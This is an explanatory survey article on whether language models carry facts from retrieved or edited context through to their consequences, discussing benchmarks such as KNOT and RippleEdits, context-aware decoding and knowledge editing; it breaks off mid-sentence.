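# Contradictions a model must infer: whether language models carry new facts from retrieved documents through to their consequences

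## What an implied contradiction is and how models are tested on it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it learns facts in the process. When asked "What is the capital of France?" with no document to read from, it answers "Paris" because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) encode the association. A fact that a model can recall without a document is a *stored fact*. Researchers call such facts parametric knowledge because the weights are the model's parameters.

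The facts a language model learns in training go out of date as governments fall, software libraries change and footballers move clubs. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents relevant to the user's question and the system gives them to the model with the question. All the text that accompanies the question is called the *context*. The model can then answer from its training or from the retrieved documents, and these can disagree because a document is newer than the training text or because it is wrong.

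Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, call this disagreement a context-memory conflict. They distinguish it from a clash between two retrieved documents and from inconsistency within the model's own memory. Memory can be inconsistent because training text often contains several values for one fact, and a keynote text, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), describes how this can leave a model uncertain and unstable. So an experimenter has to establish that a model holds a fact before calling anything a conflict. If the model never knew the old fact, the way it follows a document is weak evidence about conflicts. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, ask the model each factual question ten times and count the fact as known if the correct answer comes up most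 often. Sun and colleagues are stricter and require the model to take the same position under every wording of the question.

A model whose training text ends in early 2021 has stored that Lionel Messi plays for Barcelona. If a retrieved document contains the sentence "Messi plays for Inter Miami," this is an *explicit conflict*, because the document states a value that differs from the stored one. The pairing of these two clubs comes from *Untangle the KNOT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) had already used Messi's move to Inter Miami, but with Paris Saint-Germain, his club in between, as the old value. Which club a model has stored depends on when its training text ends. A recent model may well have stored Inter Miami, in which case there is no conflict.

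### Swapping the answer in a passage

The standard test for explicit conflicts comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions paired with passages containing the answers, and kept the questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number. Then they replaced the answer throughout the passage, usually with another entity of the same type. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the American declaration of war. A model answers "Taiwan" if it relies on the passage and "Germany" if it relies on memory.

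They summarised the outcome in a memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute. Other answers drop out of the ratio, and there were many of them.

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took T5, a text-generating model, and trained it further on a set of real search-engine questions. The resulting system did rather badly, rarely giving the substitute answer more than half the time. Its memorization ratio was 29.5% on the questions it had trained on and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never come up in that training. The second figure may be low because the model had memorized few of those answers, not because it relied more on the passages. Longpre and colleagues kept a question if the model had answered it correctly with the original passage in view,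 which does not show that the model knew the answer without the passage. On familiar material, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

Today's far larger models mostly accept false statements placed in front of them, although that trend suggested they would resist. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a single false sentence of the form "The director of this film is that person" before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. A program scored the answers by searching for the names, so it may have counted an answer that repeated the new name while disputing it as agreement. Without the sentence, Claude knew the true answer to only 52% of the questions. But on the third of the questions about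 the best-known subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.7% of the time, so ignorance of the old fact cannot be the whole explanation.

Models often, but not always, copy a document's wrong answer. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer on their own, along with documents that argued for a wrong answer. The models chose the document's answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose passages make openly counterfactual claims. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict.

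### Why copying is enough to pass

To give the substitute answer, a model needs only to find the place in the passage that matches the question and repeat the name that stands there. It need not accept that anything about the world has changed. Longpre and colleagues have a result that makes this vivid, although they were after something else. Besides T5 they tested extractive readers, which can output nothing but a stretch of the passage. For these the memorization ratio fell to almost nothing. Of course it did: once "Germany" has gone from the passage, an extractive reader has no way to produce it. The reader scores as though it had updated its beliefs about the war, when all it can do is point at words. (It still pointed at the wrong words at least 15% of the time.)

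Two later findings fit this reading. When Sun and colleagues asked three open models of about 7 billion parameters to extract a sentence from a passage, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted the models' stored knowledge. At least one contradiction was obvious, in a passage that attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. Accuracy fell when the task required some knowledge, even when the model was instructed to use only the passage.

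Jeripity Venkata reran 100 of his questions with the false sentence still in the document, but told the models to answer from their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Claude's rate of following the false sentence dropped to 7.6% and GPT-5.5's to 6.1%. The models had access to the old fact even when they followed the document, and the instruction determined which of the two values they gave.

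A high score on the substitution test shows that a model can repeat a new value on request, but not that it can use the value. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction. They reserve the term *propagation* for using a new fact as a premise in a chain of reasoning, and exclude cases where the new fact is itself the final answer.

Work on knowledge editing, in which researchers change what a model has stored, had already shown how large the gap can be between recalling a new fact and inferring its consequences. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used an editing method called ROME to rewrite facts in the weights of GPT-J, a small early model. The edited model could recall 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that depended on them, compared with 40.5% of the corresponding questions before the edit. Rewriting weights is a cruder operation than giving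 a model a document, so these figures do not carry over to retrieval. *In-context editing* is more like retrieval because it leaves the weights alone and states the new fact in the context.

### Two situations that go by one name

Papers use "implicit" and "indirect" for two situations that make different demands on a model.

In propagation, the document states the new fact outright, and the user asks about something that follows from it. For example, the document contains "Messi plays for Inter Miami", and the user asks which league Messi's club plays in.

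In an *implied conflict*, the document and background knowledge together rule out the model's stored fact, but the document never states the new one. Even if the user asks only which club Messi plays for, the model must infer the answer.

It is easy to see how the two run together. A model that has stored Messi's club has probably also stored that Messi plays in La Liga, the Spanish league. The sentence about Inter Miami contradicts that as well, and it does so without mentioning any league. Relative to the stored fact about the league, then, the plainly stated transfer is itself an implied contradiction. (Definitions vary on this: Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, require at least two inferential steps, while Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, require that nothing in the text openly retract the old belief.)

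The distinction is still worth keeping because it depends on whether any sentence in the text directly contradicts a fact the model has stored, which an experimenter can control. If one does, the model has a clear cue that its memory is out of date, and the experiment tests how far the model carries the correction through to related facts. If none does, the model may read the whole document without finding a reason to question the old fact. An experiment on propagation therefore cannot show whether models detect implied conflicts, and poor detection of implied conflicts would not show that models fail to reason from facts stated explicitly in the text.

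### Notation, and three kinds of answer

Zhong and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and the same notation works for documents. The model's memory contains $(s, r_1, o)$, while the document gives $(s, r_1, o^*)$. In the example, $s$ is Messi, $r_1$ is "plays for", $o$ is Barcelona and $o^*$ is Inter Miami.

The question adds a second relation $r_2$, such as "plays in the league", and asks for $r_2(r_1(s))$, which in this example is the league that Messi's club plays in. This is a *two-hop question*, and the club, which the question never names, is its *bridge entity*. A model can write down the intermediate step before it answers ("Messi plays for Inter Miami, and Inter Miami plays in..."), which is *written-out reasoning*, or chain of thought. It can also connect the two facts inside the network and give only the final answer, which is *latent reasoning*.

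Three answers are of interest:

- the *stored answer* $r_2(o)$, which follows if the model ignores the document;
- the *propagated answer* $r_2(o^*)$, which follows if it accepts the new fact and reasons from it;
- the *copied answer* $o^*$, the new name repeated whether or not it answers the question.

| Question | Stored answer | Propagated answer | Copied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which club does Messi play for? | Barcelona | Inter Miami | Inter Miami |
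| In which league does Messi's club play? | La Liga | Major League Soccer | Inter Miami |
| In which city does Messi live? | Barcelona | Miami | Inter Miami |

The top row of the table is the substitution test. Its weakness is that the propagated and copied answers are the same. The league question has a different answer for copying, memory and propagation. A model that answers "Inter Miami" has copied from the document, and one that answers "La Liga" has relied on memory. To answer "Major League Soccer", a model must combine the document with its stored knowledge of which league Inter Miami plays in.

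The question about the city is a worse test for two reasons. First, where a footballer plays does not strictly determine where he lives. He may commute or keep his old house, so Miami is a sensible default, but a model that declines to commit to an answer has made no logical error. Second, "Inter Miami" contains "Miami", so a program that searches the output for the expected string could credit a model with inferring the city when it only copied the club's name.

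Some questions have the same answer whether or not the model uses the document. For example, the sport Messi's club plays is football for both Barcelona and Inter Miami. Similarly, if the document had said that Messi played for Real Madrid, the answer to the league question would be La Liga for both the old club and the new one. In both cases $r_2(o) = r_2(o^*)$, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model used the document.

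A little arithmetic shows the damage. Suppose a model uses the new fact with probability $p$, otherwise answers from memory, and makes no other mistakes. When the two answers differ, its expected accuracy is $p$, which is what the experimenter wants to know. When they coincide, its accuracy is 1 whatever the value of $p$. If a share $d$ of the questions has this defect, overall accuracy comes to

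$$d + (1-d)\,p$$

and a model that ignores every document still scores $d$. With a fifth of the questions defective, that is 20% for nothing. Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping an edit only if the new answer differs from the old one.

Copied answers need the same precaution, and the position of the changed fact in the chain matters. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The right answer, Italy, is already in the premise. Because the new fact supplies the last step of the chain, a model could answer correctly by repeating its object. The football equivalent would be to ask which club Argentina's captain plays for. Such questions are still useful, since the model has to connect a sentence about Messi to a question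 that does not name him, but the final answer alone cannot show whether the model reasoned or copied.

Two further conditions concern what the model has stored. First, it must have stored the second fact, that Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer. Otherwise, a wrong answer could come from that missing fact rather than from a failure to carry the new one through. Zhong and colleagues therefore drop chains containing an unedited fact that GPT-J cannot recall. Second, the relation must allow only one value at a time. Cohen and colleagues point out that many relations allow several. For example, a document that gives someone a new sibling adds to the stored list without contradicting it. Even "plays for" conflicts with memory only because a footballer ordinarily has one club at a time. Messi also plays for Argentina, which doesn't contradict his playing for a club.

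### A document that implies the move

All the questions so far go with a document that states the transfer. For an implied conflict the document itself has to change. The following passage is constructed for illustration and reports no real match:

> In South Florida on Saturday night, Lionel Messi, wearing the captain's armband, gave the home side the lead from a free kick after ten minutes. The club's co-owner, David Beckham, watched from the stand.

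The passage doesn't name Inter Miami or Barcelona or mention a transfer, but a reader who knows some football can infer the transfer. The south Florida club that Beckham co-owns is Inter Miami. Messi captains it, so he plays for it, and since a player has one club at a time, he no longer plays for Barcelona.

Such passages are harder to write than they seem, because an experimenter who counts the stored answer as an error must be sure that the text and common background knowledge rule it out. Without the words "South Florida", this one would also fit Salford City, an English club in which Beckham has a stake. A passage in which Messi buys a house near Miami would only hint at a move, so "Barcelona" would still be a defensible answer.

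Put the same questions to a model that has read this passage, and the work involved changes:

| | The document states that Messi plays for Inter Miami | The document only implies it |
|---|---|---|
| Which club? | Copying is enough | The model has to infer the new fact |
| Which league? | The model has to infer the consequence | The model has to infer the new fact and then its consequence |

An extractive reader, which did so well on the substitution test, would fail on the right-hand side of the table because "Inter Miami" is nowhere in the text. A failure in the bottom right corner has two possible explanations. A model that answers "La Liga" may not have inferred that Messi had moved, or it may have inferred this but not applied it to the league. Asking the club question in a separate conversation helps to distinguish the two.

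There are three competing views of the evidence, and some researchers' results support more than one. The first is that models copy a stated fact but fall back on memory for its consequences. The second is that models apply a fact in the context to its consequences if they reason well enough. The third is that models cannot tell when a new fact bears on the question. This third view builds on a remark by Yamin and colleagues that, for questions like the one on the Eiffel Tower, the model has to take the first step of the chain before it can tell that the premise is relevant. Their own diagnosis is broader, that models struggle to override one stored fact while still relying on others. The views differ on whether the conflict causes the failures or the extra reasoning step would cause them anyway, whether the failures persist with true updates and written-out reasoning, whether models notice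 a contradiction that is only implied, and whether a model that has noticed an outdated fact goes on to act on the new one.

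## The view that models copy a stated fact and fall back on memory for its consequences

On the first view, a model that reads "Messi plays for Inter Miami" will name the new club when asked for it but will still answer "La Liga" when asked about the league. The best evidence for this comes from KNOT, a dataset that Liu and colleagues published in 2024. They tested models mostly from 2022 and 2023, such as Meta's LLaMA-2 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so the scores are historical. They asked three kinds of question about the same kind of altered document and, for some models, counted how often they gave the old answer.

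### One false fact per document

Liu and colleagues wanted to contradict facts that the models were likely to know. They started from Wikidata5M, a database of nearly five million people, places and things with the relations between them, and ranked the entries by PageRank, an algorithm that scores an entry by how many other important entries link to it. They drew each document's subject from the top 1% and related entries from the top 20%. Then they replaced one of the related entries with a similar one, so that the facts contradicted the database at a single point. They had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo turn the facts into a short passage and instructed it not to call anything in the passage surprising.

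One of the results is a passage about Waltham Forest, a London borough. It covers the borough's museums and the Walthamstow Garden Party, and includes the false claim that the borough contains the remote hamlet of Niaqornat, which is in Greenland.

The questions come in three kinds:

- *Extraction questions* (3,887 of them) ask for something that stands in the passage, such as the club Messi plays for.
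- *Spelled-out questions* (1,136) need a second fact from memory and name each step of the chain: "What league is Lionel Messi's sports team a part of?"
- *Hidden-path questions* (510) also need facts from memory, but the wording gives no sign of it. "In which country is Niaqornat located?" looks like a request for a single fact. To reach the propagated answer, the United Kingdom, a model has to go through Waltham Forest without being told to.

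Liu and colleagues call the last two kinds explicit and implicit reasoning, terms that describe the question. The document states the new fact outright in all three cases, so KNOT tests propagation and provides little evidence about implied conflicts.

Some of the hidden-path questions are fairer than others. A hamlet in a London borough must be in the United Kingdom, but the question in the paper's opening illustration asks where Messi lives, which his club doesn't determine.

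### What the models answered

Each model saw one solved example and could do some analysis before answering. A program marked an answer correct if it matched any known name of the right entity. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, a Meta model trained to follow instructions, scored 94.9% on extraction questions, 58.5% on spelled-out questions and 38.2% on hidden-path questions. Text-davinci-003 scored 95.1%, 63.6% and 35.5%. All 28 models in the study did worse on spelled-out questions than on extraction questions, and worse still on hidden-path questions.

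Models get multi-step questions wrong for many reasons, so low accuracy alone wouldn't support the first view. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted how often the LLaMA-2 models gave the stored answer. The last column below shows the remainder after subtracting the other two, assuming no response counted as both.

| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | Answer that follows from the document | Stored answer | Neither |
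|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 94.9% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Spelled-out | 58.5% | 13.4% | 28.1% |
| Hidden-path | 38.2% | 28.2% | 33.5% |

The stored answer almost never appears when the model can copy, but it appears in more than a quarter of responses when the path is hidden. The first view predicts this pattern.

Liu and colleagues explain it as a shortcut. The model can answer the Niaqornat question in two ways. It can go from the village to the borough given in the passage, and then to the country that contains the borough. Or it can recall the answer directly, because "Niaqornat is in Greenland" is itself a fact that a model can store. A spelled-out question makes the model less likely to rely on direct recall, because the wording directs it to the step that the document has changed.

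Experiments on much newer models fit the idea that a recalled fact competes with the document. Jeripity Venkata, whose models followed a lone false sentence nearly every time, also ran a version in which the model first gave its own answer and then saw the same sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence only 85.1% of the time in this version, and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models in the study were less likely to follow false sentences about famous subjects. The wording may have contributed to the lower rates, since "New source disagrees" prompts a model to choose between the two answers. If a hidden-path question also makes a model recall its stored answer, the model would be less likely to follow the document, but the KNOT study didn't measure this.

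The table also shows that "falls back on memory" fairly describes only a large minority of the added errors. Between extraction and spelled-out questions, accuracy falls by 36 points, while the share of stored answers rises by only 13. The other 23 or so points go to answers that are neither old nor new. For hidden-path questions, stored answers account for about half of the drop. Some of the remaining errors may be copied answers, such as "Waltham Forest" when the model was asked for a country, but Liu and colleagues didn't count those.

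### Did larger models fall back more?

The most quoted finding from KNOT is that the chat versions of LLaMA-2 gave the stored answer to hidden-path questions more often as model size increased, from 18.2% of the time at 7 billion parameters to 23.3% at 13 billion and 28.2% at 70 billion. On spelled-out questions, larger models gave it slightly less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following a path when the question provides one, but also have more stored knowledge to use as a shortcut when it doesn't. If this pattern held generally, scaling up would make propagation worse specifically on questions that don't spell out the path.

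There are reasons to doubt that it is one. The versions of LLaMA-2 without chat training show no such rise (15.7%, 15.9% and 14.9%). And in the chat models the right answers became more common too, going from 28.8% to 35.9% to 38.2%. What shrank was the pile of answers that were neither. One can compute the equivalent of the memorization ratio from Longpre and colleagues, with the propagated answer in place of the substitute:

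$$\frac{\text{stored}}{\text{stored} + \text{propagated}}$$

This comes to 39% for the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter chat models and 42% for the 70-billion-parameter one. So when a chat model gave one of the two sensible answers, its size made little difference to which one. Larger models gave more stored answers mainly because they gave fewer irrelevant ones.

### Turning up the document

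If a model relies too much on memory, an obvious remedy is to give the document more weight. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to do this without any training, called context-aware decoding, which changes how the model picks each next token (a word or part of a word).

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice at each step, once with the document and the question and once with the question alone. Call the two sets of scores $z_c$ and $z_0$. The difference $z_c - z_0$ shows how much the document has raised or lowered each token. The method adds that difference on again, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

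$$\text{softmax}\big[z_c + \alpha\,(z_c - z_0)\big] = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_c - \alpha\,z_0\big]$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. For conflicts between document and memory, Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, which makes the new score $2z_c - z_0$.

Their example is a document that lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, an early LLaMA model still answered "Two". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Two" scores 7 without the document and 5 with it, while "Three" scores 2 without it and 4 with it. Ordinary decoding uses the scores with the document, so it picks "Two". The adjustment doubles those scores and subtracts the scores without the document. "Two" then has $2 \times 5 - 7 = 3$ and "Three" has $2 \times 4 - 2 = 6$, so the adjusted scores favour "Three". On the substitution test of Longpre and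 colleagues, the method raised a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 9.6% to 37.7%.

Liu and colleagues tried it on five models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. It raised four models' scores on extraction questions by up to 4.2 points and did not lower the fifth's score. All five models got worse on hidden-path questions. Tulu-7B, an instruction-following model built on LLaMA, gained 0.9 points on extraction questions but lost 8.6 on spelled-out questions and 15.7 on hidden-path questions, where it fell from 27.1% to 11.4%.

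Why would it hurt? Liu and colleagues hypothesise that the method makes it harder for a model to reach its own knowledge, and the arithmetic shows how this could happen. Take the question about the league of Messi's club, again with invented scores:

| Candidate answer | Without the document | With the document | Adjusted, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Liga | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Major League Soccer | 2 | 5 | 8 |
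| Inter Miami | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |

The model gets this right before the adjustment. The adjustment makes the stored answer less likely, as intended, but it gives the biggest boost to whichever answer the document raised the most. That tends to be a name printed in the document, so the model ends up copying it.

Writing out the steps doesn't avoid the problem, because the method favors tokens that depend on the document, and the second fact in the chain doesn't depend on it. Suppose the model has written "Inter Miami plays in". The continuation "Major League Soccer" comes from memory, so the model would give it about the same score with or without the document, say 6 both times. Its adjusted score is $2 \times 6 - 6 = 6$. A phrase from the passage that scores 5 with the document and 2 without it gets an adjusted score of $2 \times 5 - 2 = 8$ and overtakes it.

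The KNOT results fit this account but don't prove it, because Liu and colleagues report only accuracies under context-aware decoding, not which wrong answers replaced the right ones. On spelled-out questions, one model, Alpaca-7B, even gained 3.4 points. Later work also fits this account. Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, used the method on ordinary multi-step questions with no planted conflict. When the models got a single retrieved paragraph, which contained the answer to at most 28% of the questions in each of three datasets, context-aware decoding lowered both models' scores on all three. When the models could search step by step, it helped Qwen2 and hurt Llama 3. Part of Qwen2's gain came from following the required output format more often.

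Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, found that context-aware decoding can make a correct answer wrong even when the model's memory and the document agree. Asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, a model correctly answered "Michael Gambon" without a document. Given a passage that named Gambon, it still answered correctly under ordinary decoding, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris", the first actor. Their fix compares the model's token choices with and without the document. If the choices agree and the model is confident without the document, the fix keeps that token. Otherwise, it uses the choice made with the document if the model is confident in it, and a contrastive method in the few remaining cases.

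Reducing models' reliance on memory made them worse at inferring consequences. It should have helped if, as the first view might claim, models failed simply because memory in general outweighed the document. A model needs to drop one stored fact (where Niaqornat is) and keep another (which country Waltham Forest is in), and adjusting the overall balance between document and memory can't do both.

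### Prompting and fine-tuning

Rewording the request did no better, although *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had found that wording matters a great deal for extracting a stated answer. Its best prompt presented the document as someone's statement ("Bob said...") and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", which discourages a model from treating the question as one about the world. Combined with a written instruction, this cut text-davinci-003's memorization ratio from 35.2% to 9.1%. Adding solved examples with false facts lowered it to 3.0%.

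Liu and colleagues tried two of these combinations on the same five smaller models, and neither improved any model on hidden-path questions. Vicuna-7B lost 43 points on extraction. No theory of memory predicts such a large drop in copying, so the unfamiliar format probably caused it.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, was the only remedy that helped every model on every kind of question. Human annotators wrote answers to 819 questions, including the reasoning that connects the document to background knowledge. The table gives the change in percentage points for two of the five models.

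| | Extraction | Spelled-out | Hidden-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, "Bob" prompt with instruction | −7.2 | +2.7 | −3.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, context-aware decoding | +2.3 | −1.1 | −12.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning | +25.9 | +22.0 | +10.8 |
| Tulu-7B, "Bob" prompt with instruction | −3.3 | −3.9 | −0.8 |
| Tulu-7B, context-aware decoding | +0.9 | −8.6 | −15.7 |
| Tulu-7B, fine-tuning | +3.4 | +2.6 | +0.4 |

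LLaMA-7B gained the most from fine-tuning, but it had no earlier training in following instructions, so some of its gain must come from learning how to answer questions. Tulu-7B already had that training, and its score barely changed. After fine-tuning, no model scored above 60.2% on spelled-out questions or 32.9% on hidden-path ones. Only 26 of the training questions were hidden-path questions, so this was hardly a full test of what training can do.

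It is also unclear what the successful models learned. The annotators' answers showed them how to trust the document and how to write out intermediate steps. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two, so its results fit both the first view and the view that models only need to reason properly. *Context-DPO* (2024) later described a training method aimed more directly at trust in the document. It pairs two chains of reasoning for the same question, one that follows the altered fact and one "stubborn" chain that follows the original, and trains the model to prefer the former. Both chains have their steps written out, so the training teaches the model which facts to use.

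### Cats that eat cabbages

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023), an earlier study related to KNOT, raises a difficult question about the right answers. Li, Yu and Ettinger gave five early models sentences like "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with..." and compared the probability of "cabbages" with that of "fish". They used 128 items from psychology experiments and generated more than 10,000 others.

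On the generated items, GPT-3 preferred "cabbages" 71% of the time after the hypothetical premise and 15% of the time without it. Three of the four smaller models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and MPNet) also moved towards "cabbages". At first sight, these models accept a premise that contradicts their knowledge and infer a consequence from it, which they couldn't do if the first view were right.

But "vegetarians" and "cabbages" often appear together in ordinary text, so a model could shift towards "cabbages" just because "vegetarians" is nearby, whatever the sentence means. To test this, Li and colleagues kept the premise but made the next sentence about the real world: "In reality, families feed cats with..." The right word is now "fish", and only a model that relies on the nearby word should still prefer "cabbages".

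| Preference for "cabbages", generated items | After the hypothetical | After "In reality" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 28.0% |

The four smaller models hardly reacted to the return to reality, and BERT's preference shifted in the wrong direction. GPT-3 reacted, but its preference fell only from 69% to 56% on the hand-written items. Li and colleagues suspect that it did better on the generated items partly because the cue word was further from the blank.

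A further test used "the pets" instead of "cats", so that models couldn't rely on knowledge about cats. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, whereas "Because the pets are vegetarians" implies that they are. The smaller models barely distinguished the two on the generated items. GPT-3 chose "fish" 48% of the time after "if" and 32% after "because", which shows only limited sensitivity to the grammar.

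Li and colleagues also report that models override their knowledge better when that knowledge is stronger. This would count against the first view, but their measure doesn't really support the claim. For each item, they took the log-probability of "cabbages" minus that of "fish", once without the premise and once with it, and found that the two differences rise together. That may only mean that a model which already favoured "cabbages" without the premise still favours it with the premise.

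In the "In reality" errors, the models followed the passage when they should have used stored knowledge, which is the reverse of falling back on memory. So these early models had no general preference for memory. Word cues might reconcile the two sets of results. A model follows the text when it contains the answer or a word that strongly suggests it. Otherwise, the strongest remaining association is often the stored one. This is a conjecture that joins two studies of different models, but it is arguably the simplest version of the first view, and it does not assume that models resist new information.

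It also means that some of the correct answers on KNOT may involve little reasoning. "Major League Soccer" is strongly associated with "Inter Miami", so a model could produce it because the passage names the club, without connecting the club to Messi. The 58.5% on spelled-out questions could therefore overstate how often LLaMA-2-70B-Chat used the new fact as a premise.

### The comparison that KNOT lacks

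Liu and colleagues used an entity's PageRank as a proxy for whether a model had memorized the contradicted fact, rather than checking each model. They showed that LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, answering without documents, was more accurate when the subject of the question ranked higher. This supports the proxy on average, but even the top tenth of five million entries includes many obscure places, and a 7-billion-parameter model may not have memorized where Niaqornat is. The same applies to the second fact, which country Waltham Forest is in.

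The three kinds of question differ in more than whether they spell out the path. Hidden-path questions involve different relations from spelled-out ones, and they take 2.7 steps on average rather than two. The longer chains could explain part of the drop from 58.5% to 38.2%.

The earlier results may not hold for newer models. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) gave eleven later models an adapted version of the hidden-path questions. Accuracy was still only 16% to 27%, though the two versions are not directly comparable.

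The most serious gap is that KNOT contains no documents that agree with memory. For example, the Niaqornat question could be paired with a passage about Avannaata, the municipality in Greenland where the village actually lies. The model would have to take the same steps, from village to municipality to country, but with no conflict to override. If LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 90% on questions like that, the conflict would be causing most of the errors. If it scored 45%, the extra steps would be the main obstacle, and the contradiction would matter much less than the first view supposes. We can't tell which is true even from the cases in KNOT where models give the stored answer, because a model that fails to follow the steps and has to guess will naturally give that answer too.

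## The view that a fact in the context carries its consequences if the model reasons well enough

The second view holds that a model can use a fact stated in the context in any inference it is able to make, and that when it misses the fact's consequences, the usual cause is weak reasoning. For example, a model that reads "Messi plays for Inter Miami" and still answers "La Liga" when asked which league he plays in may have got a two-step question wrong, as models often do even when nothing contradicts their memory. If this view is right, a stronger model, or the same model with some guidance on how to chain facts, should give more answers that follow from the new fact, without trusting the document any more than before.

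Most of the evidence comes from knowledge editing, where researchers can write a new fact into a model's weights or state it in the prompt, then ask the same follow-up questions. Models have usually answered far more of these questions correctly when the fact was in the prompt. That is encouraging for retrieval, but weight editing can damage a model in ways that a document can't, so outperforming it is only weak evidence that models carry retrieved facts through to their consequences.

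### What should change when one fact changes

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, around this comparison. They define the *ripple effect* of an edit $(s, r, o) \to (s, r, o^*)$ as the set of other facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the new state of the world. The set can be large or small. Moving Rome to France changes the Colosseum's country and the language of the city, among much else, while giving the musician Prince an extra sibling changes rather little. They use the second edit, with one Nicholas Carminowe as the new sibling, to illustrate six criteria:

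| Criterion | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from a rule about the relation | Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | Chains that continue from the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Chains that reach the edited subject from elsewhere | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe |
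| Subject aliasing | The same subject under another name | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Other values, where a relation allows several | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Facts that the edit should leave alone | Prince's mother is the same |

The question about the league of Messi's club belongs under Compositionality I. Under Compositionality II and subject aliasing, the right answer is the new object itself, so a model with the edit in its prompt can pass by copying. The last two criteria test whether a model leaves other facts unchanged, so an edit that changed only one sentence would get full marks on them.

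The edits cover 2,000 recent additions to the Wikidata database, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues applied them with three weight-editing methods. MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary training updates into narrowly targeted ones, ROME rewrites a single weight matrix, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. The in-context alternative was a simple prompt that began "Imagine that", gave the new fact and then asked the question.

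On the facts about random subjects, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 48.7% across the criteria after ROME and 82.5% with the prompt. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, averaged 58.3% and 81.0%. Across all three sets of facts, the prompt was ahead by more than 10 points for GPT-NeoX and by 29 for LLaMA. The prompt improved inference as well as leaving other facts unchanged. LLaMA's logical generalization score on popular subjects was 22.0% after ROME and 57.2% with the prompt. ROME did better in some cases. On recent facts, for example, GPT-NeoX answered 54.3% of the Compositionality I questions correctly after ROME and only 29.0% with the prompt. Cohen and colleagues also scored each method only on the edits that had succeeded, so the methods did not face exactly the same questions.

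The errors are more relevant to the dispute with the first view. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures for each model and method. When LLaMA failed with the new fact in its prompt, it gave the old answer in only 11% of cases. It declined to answer in 71%, with words like "unknown" or "a mystery", and produced something else in 18%. In KNOT, by contrast, stored answers made up nearly half of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's errors on hidden-path questions. The phrase "Imagine that" in Cohen and colleagues' prompts may discourage the old answer by implying that the usual facts don't apply. But a model that answers "unknown" hasn't attempted the inference either, so these failures fit neither view well. GPT-3, the largest model in Cohen and colleagues' study, declined to answer 49% of a sample of logical generalization questions, compared with 28% for the much smaller LLaMA.

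### Why an edit to the weights stays where it is

ROME treats part of one layer of the network as a lookup table. When the model reads the subject of a fact, such as "the tallest building in the world", that layer receives a vector $k$, the key, and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. The output helps the model produce "Burj Khalifa". ROME works out the output $v^*$ that would produce the new object instead, and replaces the matrix with

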